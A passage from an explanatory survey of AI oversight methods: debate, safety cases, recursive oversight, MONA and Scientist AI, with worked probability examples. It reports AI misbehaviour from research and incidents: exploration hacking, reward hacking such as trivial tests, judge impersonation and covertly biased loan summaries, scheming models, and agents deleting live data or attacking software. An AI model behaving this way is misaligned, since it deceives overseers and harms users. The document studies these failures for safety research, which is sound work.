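| What could change the answer | A new guideline or an edit to the code | A shift change or a new patient |

Predictions also cause a technical problem. The method for counting primes can check a long simulation too, but only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise, as Irving and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater can tell a story in which each step is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. For example, five independent events that each have an 80 per cent chance will all happen only about a third of the time. An opponent could answer with a different plausible story, but a dishonest opponent could do the same to a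 fair prediction. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### Four claims, from training to deployment

In a *safety case*, developers argue step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system will not cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent slightly better than people at AI research. The company that built it worries that it might sabotage research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre.

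The first claim is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. The main threat to this claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method, which they call a major gap.

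The second claim is that an agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases. This claim is supported by comparing the debate with an impossibly long process that would follow every argument and counterargument to its end and ask a judge about each. For the claim to hold, the debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process has to arrive at the truth. The process won't do so if the judges share a bias, because every line of argument ends with a judge's answer.

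The third claim is that the error rate stays low after deployment. The company keeps holding debates about the agent's work and retrains the agent on the verdicts, so that it adapts when its tasks change.

The fourth claim is that the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with the errors that remain. Here the safety case moves from the truth of the agent's outputs to the consequences of using them. Debate cannot establish this claim, because even an agent that won every debate honestly would provide no evidence that the datacentre is offline. Buhl and colleagues would support the claim with *threat modelling*, which here means working out how the agent could do harm and how many bad actions that would take.

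Debate still helps with the fourth claim. The company uses a finished paper only if it passes several debates in a row, which makes sabotage harder. But the debates about the agent's individual steps are for retraining, and they can take place after the agent has acted. In those debates, the judge is asked whether a step is the right next action for answering the research question, and a step could be right for the research and still damage something else.

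Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements, so their argument would not cover the debate about going live tonight. They say nobody can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

### When a low average error rate is enough

The fourth claim relies on a low-stakes setting, an idea that Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, defined precisely. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost, and let $k$ be the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to lose no more than about

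$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a perfectly aligned system. The square root means that a hundred times as many decisions should cost only ten times as much in total, because retraining keeps correcting the system. The product $\rho k$ is roughly the damage the system can do before a correction. If that is small compared with everything at stake, only its average behaviour matters.

Suppose the research agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1 per cent of them are bad, or ten on average. If sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance that a run contains enough of them is about one in four million. If one bad action is enough, the chance is over 99.99 per cent, even though the agent is just as honest.

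An agent that wanted to cause harm would choose when to make its errors. An average of ten per run could mean 30 errors in every third run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, but the limit on errors must also hold within each run, and the resets must stop the agent from continuing a plan in the next one.

Christiano adds that low stakes for each decision don't make the whole situation safe. A society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands, even if people could have reversed any one of them.

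The dosing software operates in a high-stakes setting if a wrong dose can kill a patient before anybody notices. Retraining the system the next morning would help only later patients. Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth claims both fail in such settings. One fix they suggest is to debate several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. The verdict would then come before the harm, but they do not expect this to repair the fourth claim completely.

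### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

In the debate about primes, Bob could always find the wrong half because he could count, but real debaters have limited time and ability. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem seen in debates between people, called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. Both sides may know that a flaw exists, but neither can find it, so the honest debater can't point it out to the judge.

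*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

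For a software change, this means Alice needs good tests. Bob may doubt that any one test proves much, but enough tests together can make it likely that the code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with a similar amount of computing power. An honest Alice can also win if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion.

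Some correct arguments are not stable. If an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being true, its conclusion has about a 90 per cent chance when each step has a 99.9 per cent chance, but only about a 37 per cent chance when each step has a 99 per cent chance. Few people could tell 99.9 per cent from 99 per cent when judging a single step, so the protocol rejects such arguments even when they are right.

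The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, which a July 2026 revision corrected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because unstable arguments lose whether they are true or false. "Safe" here means that a false argument does not win. If the hospital rejected a correct change because the argument for it was unstable, heavy patients would keep getting a third too much of the drug. Even a perfect solution to obfuscated arguments would improve only the verdict about the calculation.

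### Experiments with judges

The best evidence that debate helps in training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only the solution, and the stronger model learned to exploit the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all of the stronger model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

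In the debate runs, a critic trained alongside the solver argued against each solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak. Staying near the peak matters more when nobody has the true answers, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training. The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

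*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the score for recognising both right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough for a question like the dosing calculation.

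Debate has had mixed results with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology in debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after people read a debate, but didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

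Those percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. That is good evidence of improvement, but the group is too small to show that the final accuracy was better than a coin toss. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3 per cent. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be due to chance. The earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and had better results, with 70.1 per cent accuracy for people and 78.5 per cent for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

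Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway people. Each of 369 participants read a debate about which of two suspects committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary bad rhetoric may have less effect.

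All of these experiments measured whether judges reached the right answer, and some also measured confidence. None asked a judge whether someone should act on the answer, partly because accuracy is easier to score. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, which have no correct answer.

A test in *No Action Without a NOD* (2026) comes closer to a decision about what to do. As a baseline, an AI judge chooses among three possible next actions for a customer service agent. It is told to consider factual accuracy, company policy and what the user wants, then cast one vote. The judge has to pick one, so if all three actions are bad, its choice is at best the least bad.

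*DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents should ask before acting, using pairs of scenarios that differ in a single feature, such as whether anyone can undo a deletion. Researchers could use the same method to measure decisions in debate experiments. For the dosing change, they could run both debates with and without a quick way to restore the old version. This difference should not affect the verdict on the calculation, but it may change the verdict on going live.

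Such an experiment would also have to record what happens after the verdict. In *DelegationBench*, models checked with the user less often when doing a task themselves than their judgements about proposed actions suggested. *SEAM* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that fill in forms on a computer. When asked separately whether to proceed, reasoning models said to stop on 90 to 97 per cent of harmful tasks, but also on 9 to 15 per cent of harmless ones. Without that question, the agents usually noticed the conflict and went ahead anyway, much as Mythos 5 did in the replays of the AISI incident.

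### One debate or two

There is a good case for holding a single debate about whether to act. The debaters can argue about harm, just as they argued about the passport in the debate about Bali. A critic who wants to win has good reason to mention the nurses' habit if it will persuade the judge. Irving and colleagues add that a debater can warn about a dangerous proposal without showing the judge most of it, which could help if reading the proposal is itself risky. A single debate also takes less of the judge's time, and the hospital has only one decision to make.

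But a debate follows one line of argument, and the critic will choose the line most likely to win. If the critic wins by describing the nurses' habit, the hospital learns nothing about the calculation. If the verdict is also used as a training reward, the author loses reward for correct code because of that habit. Over many verdicts, the system could learn to avoid proposing corrections that staff have found ways around.

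A single line of argument also makes it hard to add up several moderate risks. The hospital might have one pharmacist fewer than usual, a slow process for restoring the old version and a new nurse on the ward. One of these alone might not be enough to stop the change, but all three together might be. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the considerations and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works when the considerations simply add up, but are unsure about other cases.

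The two questions also need different burdens of proof. Liu's participants had to name the more likely culprit, so being 60 per cent sure was enough. A court should not convict anyone on that basis. For the dosing change, suppose a night of correct doses is worth $G = 1$, a wrong calculation costs $L = 20$, and a double adjustment by the nurses costs $H = 30$. If the chance of a double adjustment is $h = 0.1$, the rule for acting requires

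$$q > \frac{L + hH}{G + L} = \frac{20 + 3}{21} \approx 1.10,$$

which is impossible. If the hospital first warns the nurses and $h$ falls to 0.01, the change is worth making once the judge is more than about 97 per cent sure of the calculation.

That standard is demanding for current forms of debate. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version for factual questions in which the judge should stay at 50-50 unless one side has made a fully satisfactory case. After months of practice with human debaters, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time. They were confidently wrong on 6 or 7 per cent of all questions, so the error rate among their confident verdicts was at least that high.

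A supporter of the single debate could reply that the hospital only needs to tell the judge to demand 97 per cent. This would work if the judge assessed the calculation and the other risks separately, but then the judge would be answering two questions anyway. If the judge reports only 90 per cent confidence that the change should go live, nobody can tell whether the hospital needs more test patients or a notice to the nurses.

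The second debate should still use the result of the first, including how sure the judge was. For a change that affects only the colour of a warning label, one debate or none would be enough.

Winning both debates would not authorise the change. In the safety case, the judge is usually a model that imitates human judges, and predicting what the chief pharmacist would say is not the same as getting the chief pharmacist's permission. The chief pharmacist could use the two verdicts to accept the calculation tonight, tell the wards to stop adjusting doses by hand, and switch the software over in the morning.

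## Recursive oversight: checking the parts and approving the step

Recursive oversight is meant to cover all the branches of an argument by having AI assistants answer each part of a question. In a debate, by contrast, the judge follows one disputed branch.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version called *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a hard question into sub-questions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to predict this team's answers. The improved system replaces the old copies, so the team can handle slightly harder questions. After many rounds, the system should come close to what a very large team of people could work out.

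Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what risks each one has. The question about cost leads to one about construction, and then to what similar projects cost. Someone can check the answers to questions near the bottom, such as how many people use a bus route today, against records. The top question is which design is better, and the city will probably build the one that is chosen.

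So people check the lowest answers for truth, but treat the top answer as a reason to act. Somewhere in between, they have to decide how much a shorter journey is worth and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgements, and hope the system will learn these along with the facts.

Their experiments did not test that hope. They used five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, broke up the questions. The system learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. It also learned to answer without breaking up the questions, so there may be no sub-answers to inspect after training.

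*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which assistants trained on simpler tasks help a user evaluate work that is too hard for the user to judge alone. The user's feedback trains a *reward model* to recognise good work, and the reward model then grades an agent during training. If the agent is learning to write fantasy novels, one assistant might summarise the plot and another check the grammar.

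### A hundred answers, each probably right

Suppose the top answer depends on 100 sub-answers, each right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, the same as for the 100-step argument in a debate. To raise this to 99 per cent, each sub-answer must be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because many errors wouldn't change the top answer. For example, a slightly wrong passenger count on one bus route is unlikely to change which design is better.

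Asking each sub-question several times can help. If three copies answer every sub-question and the person takes the majority answer, the chance that all 100 are right rises to about 97 per cent. But this assumes that the copies make different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones. If all three copies share half their errors, the chance is only about 60 per cent.

Shared errors can also make the figure look better. Suppose every answer relies on one assumption that has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and there are no other sources of error. Then there is a 99 per cent chance that all 100 answers are right. The expected number of wrong answers is still one, but the answers are now either all right or all wrong. If they are all wrong, they may still agree with each other, so comparing them may not reveal the error.

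Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent or whether training can dampen them. They also warn that the breakdown has to cover every aspect of the work, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates.

A tree of correct answers can leave out harm. Suppose one transport design carries more passengers at a lower cost, but nobody asked about risks. The city could approve it without learning that construction would close the only road to the hospital for a year. Better accuracy would not help, since none of the answers is wrong.

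Adding a question about risks helps, but someone still has to think of each hazard, as with a patch's specification. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent criticise the breakdown and point out omissions. This second agent would probably catch the road closure, but two agents with similar training may overlook the same unfamiliar hazard.

### Approving a step by looking ahead

Christiano had earlier proposed designing an agent around the judgement about action. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider best on reflection, rather than pursuing an outcome of its own. If the operator would disapprove of closing the hospital road, the agent has no reason to close it, even if that would get the line built sooner.

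The operator's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes the operator knows whether it will. If the operator rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent drives across. If the operator instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a detour and 0 to a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the agent takes the detour because its rating is higher.

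Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $V(s')$ is the total reward that follows from the next situation, $s'$. An early step can therefore earn credit for setting up a trick that pays off later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

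$$r(s,a) + A(s,a).$$

Here $A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. Later rewards do not feed back into the training of earlier steps, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in the first two. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered very little.

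The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on tests that neither agent had written.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

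The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without setting off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and then to reject the loan. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply, but MONA's did not. MONA scored about 70 per cent, roughly the best possible without using nationality. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the ordinary agent, even though it was secretly breaking the rule.

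The third setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the released data and adds a small pilot in which a trained classifier replaces the ideal overseer.

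| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best trained overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a very short training run, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. As Heath says, the result does not show whether the classifier prevented the trick or was just too weak to teach the agent anything.

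### What the approval covers

In principle, the overseer approves a step if it looks like a good one to take, given what will probably follow. This approval tests the truth of a statement only where a false statement would make the step worse.

The approvals in the first two experiments were much narrower. One overseer graded whether the tests were valid and correct, the other checked for mentions of nationality, and neither had to predict harm. These experiments are good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes the incentive for a multi-step trick, but they provide little evidence about how well an overseer can foresee danger. Only the approval in the grid experiment was based on real foresight, which the researchers had calculated from a perfect player's moves.

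Approving a step by checking its results afterwards can be less safe than relying on a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loans by having a second model, which was no longer learning, make the decision from each summary, and using the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to use nationality. Developers can still measure outcomes to evaluate a finished agent, as long as they don't use those measurements as the approval.

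If the reward is sound, MONA makes an agent perform worse by having it ignore later results. The agent will also rarely learn a brilliant plan that its overseer can't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for much more capable systems, whose harmful plans people might not be able to recognise. They do not recommend it for current systems.

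In *MONA*, a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah base the case for MONA on the assumptions that single actions are easier to judge than long plans and that tricks within a single step are usually less dangerous. Both are plausible for small steps, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live data and backups with one call. MONA would have helped there only if the overseer had recognised that the call was dangerous. The paper advises making each step too small to do unacceptable harm, which is hard when a storage provider offers a delete command with no undo.

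Approval in this sense is a grade the overseer gives during training, so it also differs from authorisation. The agent may later work for customers who have never dealt with the overseer or agreed to any of the agent's actions.

### Safety research that decides a deployment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a use of AI where the top answer matters a great deal. Under a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form, AI agents would do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. People and agents would combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, which gives the probability that the new model is not *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is good enough, the company would deploy the model and use it to help assess its successor.

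Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go catastrophically wrong even if the research agents aren't sabotaging anything. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and human judgement about it is often flawed. Researchers can't safely test whether a model would do serious harm if given the chance, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about real use.

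They give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. There may be far more research than people can read carefully, and some of it may use arguments that no human can follow.

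Even if every paper is sound, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but share an assumption about how models work. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the company starts with a 20 per cent probability that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a clean result, which a safe model would always produce and a scheming one would produce a third of the time. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000.

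Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests. The probability of scheming is then about 1 in 81, and another hundred papers with the same assumption would not lower it.

This changes the decision. Under the rule for acting, if releasing a scheming model would do 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, the company needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the model is safe. The first calculation gives a figure well above that, but the second gives only 98.8 per cent, and more research of the same kind can't justify the full release. If the company instead kept the model offline and limited its work, so that the harm would be only 50 times the benefit, 98.8 per cent would be just enough to justify a limited release.

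In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like a false shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say that safety research can't rely on this, because the company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. A limited release would provide some feedback, but a scheming model might behave well until it had more freedom.

They consider two main remedies. One is to train agents on tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But nobody can measure whether it has carried over without being able to grade the harder task. The other is to break hard judgements into easier ones, as in amplification. Some of the parts will still be matters of judgement, though, and current methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that share errors.

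The paper also proposes condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly, and having one team hide errors in a set of papers to see whether another team can find them. It reports no experiments of its own. Its argument that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is plausible but unproven. Its warning about shared assumptions is stronger, because it applies even if every agent is honest and careful.

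### Where to put the action check

A company could check whether it is safe to act only at the top of the tree, or at every level. Suppose the tree has one main question, ten below it and a hundred below those. Reviewers could spend weeks on a single check at the top, but checking every question would require 111 checks, most of them probably quick and automated. Even if each check wrongly stopped harmless work only 0.4 per cent of the time, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March test, about 36 per cent of harmless projects would be wrongly stopped at least once, assuming independent errors.

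A check only at the top comes too late to prevent harm done along the way. Research agents run code and use the internet, and one that behaved like Mythos 5 could attack a stranger's software project before anyone read its findings. The reviewers at the top may also see only summaries that leave out a hazard an assistant noticed.

Checks at every level miss harm that appears only when the parts are combined. Each loan summary could be read as an ordinary description of someone's finances, and the bias was clear only when the researchers compared summaries for different nationalities. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the steps leading to a disastrous result might each look best to the people approving them.

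It is better to run action checks at the top and wherever an assistant does something that affects the outside world. An assistant that only counts bus passengers doesn't need one, but it should still report anything it notices that could make the final decision dangerous. Reporting takes little effort and gives the reviewers at the top something to investigate.

For the assistants that do act, Leike and colleagues suggest blocking unacceptable actions. A penalty is weaker, because an agent may accept it in return for a larger reward later. They expect that people will sometimes also need AI help to decide which actions to block.

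They also suggest having an agent write a plan for a user to approve before another part of the system carries it out. For a new model, the plan could specify what the model may access and how the company would withdraw it. The people who approve the plan need the authority to release the model, and they should get advice from someone who doesn't share the researchers' assumptions. If asked whether the release is safe, the agents that wrote the ten papers would probably base their answer on the same assumption as the papers.

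## Scientist AI: one predictor asked about truth and about harm

Scientist AI is a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who created the Montréal non-profit LawZero to develop it. A single model, the *predictor*, estimates both whether a statement is true and whether acting on it would do harm. Separate code then decides what to do. Because one model makes both estimates, its harm estimate may rely on the same assumptions as the work it judges, which would make it a weak check.

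Bengio worries that current models pick up goals nobody chose, because they learn first to imitate people and then to please them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model that gains nothing from the effects of its answers.

### Learning from what people write

The predictor receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, which averages the predictions of a broad range of theories about the world, giving more weight to theories that explain the data better.

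Most of the data is text by people who may be mistaken or lying, so before training, software labels each item as either a fact or something somebody said. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems count as facts. For a line from the Flat Earth Society's website, the software records that the society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, which is a true record of a false claim.

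When the predictor learns to explain why someone wrote that line, it also has to give a probability that the claim is true. Users can then ask it about the Earth itself, not just about what a person would say.

Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A model rewarded for forecasts that came true after release could do well by forecasting a bank run that the forecast itself would cause, much as the radiotherapy model's AUC rose once the hospital followed it. In Scientist AI, the data is fixed before training starts, so training doesn't favour predictors that cause bank runs, though the predictor can still learn that publishing a forecast would cause one.

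The 2026 paper lists what the labelling software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments, so the case for the design is still theoretical.

### Giving an answer is an action

The separate code treats releasing an answer as an action that can do harm. Designers first choose a harmful event, $H$. The code asks the predictor how likely $H$ is if it releases the answer, $p_r$, and if it withholds the answer, $p_w$. It withholds the answer when the increase in log-odds reaches a threshold $\theta$:

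$$\log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}-\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}\ \ge\ \theta.$$

Suppose someone asks which pumping station's loss would hurt a town most, and the predictor is 95 per cent sure of the answer. The chance of an attack on the water supply is 1 in 10,000 if the code withholds the answer and 3 in 10,000 if the code releases it. Releasing it therefore raises the log-odds of an attack by about 1.1. If $\theta$ is 0.7, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds, the code withholds the answer, and would do so even if the predictor were more certain of it.

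Scientist AI separates the question of truth from the question of harm more cleanly than debate or recursive oversight does. The stakes determine whether the user receives a probability, but they don't change its value. The small models that Yamin and colleagues tested failed to keep the two separate, because their probabilities changed when they were given the consequences of an error.

A rise in log-odds is a poor measure of expected harm, though. Releasing the answer about the pumping station adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of an attack. If another answer raised the chance from 30 to 35 per cent, the log-odds would rise by only 0.23 and the code would release it, even though it would add 250 times as much expected harm. The test also leaves out how useful the answer is, which the basic rule for acting would include.

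The test assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. For example, silence could endanger a patient who has vomited blood and asks whether to go to hospital.

The test doesn't check whether an action is authorised either. Designers could define $H$ to include acting without permission, but the code would then rely on the predictor's guess about who had agreed to what, which would be less reliable than a record of permissions.

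### The worst plausible theory

An average over theories can hide a serious risk that only one of them predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a more cautious rule. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can be sure of not underestimating a risk if it uses its members' highest estimate of harm. Real theories don't all fit equally well, so the rule first drops the implausible ones.

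Say an agent wants to update the software on the town's water pumps, and the harm would be a day without water. There are three theories about what will happen:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps restart normally | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| The pumps restart slowly | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| A fault in the old valves stops the pumps restarting | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average chance of harm is

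$$0.6\times0.01+0.3\times0.02+0.1\times0.5=0.062.$$

If all three theories are plausible, the cautious value is the highest of the three, 0.5. With a limit of 0.1, an overseer would allow the update based on the average but block it based on the cautious value. If the valves have the fault, the average understates the risk by a factor of eight.

The rule ranks theories by weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. For the valve fault, the combined weight is 1, so the rule keeps it only if $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, the valve fault would be excluded and the cautious value would fall to 0.02, which is lower than the average. A badly chosen $\alpha$ can therefore make the cautious rule less cautious than using the average.

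The rule comes with a guarantee if $\alpha$ is small enough. Let $w$ be the weight of the true theory and $w_0$ its weight before any evidence. A new observation $z$ multiplies $1/w$ by

$$\frac{P_{\text{all}}(z)}{P_{\text{true}}(z)},$$

where $P_{\text{all}}(z)$ is the probability of $z$ averaged over all the theories by weight, and $P_{\text{true}}(z)$ is its probability under the true theory. Since the true theory generates the observations, the expected value of this ratio is at most 1. So $1/w$ is not expected to rise, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. In other words, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta w_0$.

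Now choose $\alpha$ below $\delta w_0$. The combined weight in the plausibility test is never more than 1, so the true theory always passes. The highest estimate among the theories kept is then at least as high as the true risk:

$$P(H\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{\text{theories kept}}P(H\mid\text{theory}).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for every action at every step.

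The guarantee can make the rule overly cautious. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.1 and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. If it starts at one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005. With $\alpha$ that small, the rule keeps some extremely unlikely theories, and it blocks the action if any one of them predicts a disaster.

The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list and that a computer can calculate all the weights and harm probabilities exactly. Neither assumption is realistic for a model of the whole world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues add that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the weights.

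A simpler version, for independent observations, uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. For the pumps, the products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.05, so this version also picks the valve fault and gives 0.5. It works only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount. It also doesn't apply to an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because that agent's observations aren't independent.

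### Exploding slot machines

The same researchers tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which the agent had to work out from the payouts. Any payout above a set limit made the machine explode and ended the game, so seeking reward conflicted with staying safe. A game lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games.

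With $\alpha$ close to 0, the cautious rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a check that used the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule balances safety and reward better than averaging does.

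Even a check that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10 per cent chance of harm per pull. If every pull carried that risk, a full game would have a 93 per cent chance of ending in an explosion. A limit on single actions has to account for how many actions the agent will take.

The test was also easy, because the true pattern was always among the 1,024 the agent considered. Each pattern started with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. For larger values, the rule still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required. But with a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, and its overestimates were mostly for safer actions, where they mattered less.

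The cautious rule has a clearer advantage when no evidence can settle which theory is true. Suppose one theory counts harm that happened and another counts harm that a sensor recorded. As long as the sensor works, both fit the data equally well. An agent then proposes to disable the sensor, which is certain to cause harm under the first theory but harmless under the second. If the first theory has a weight of 0.05, the average probability of harm is 0.05, so a limit of 0.1 lets the agent proceed. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the cautious rule keeps both theories and blocks the action the first time the agent tries it, without the overseer having to find out which theory is right.

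### Why training might produce a safe predictor

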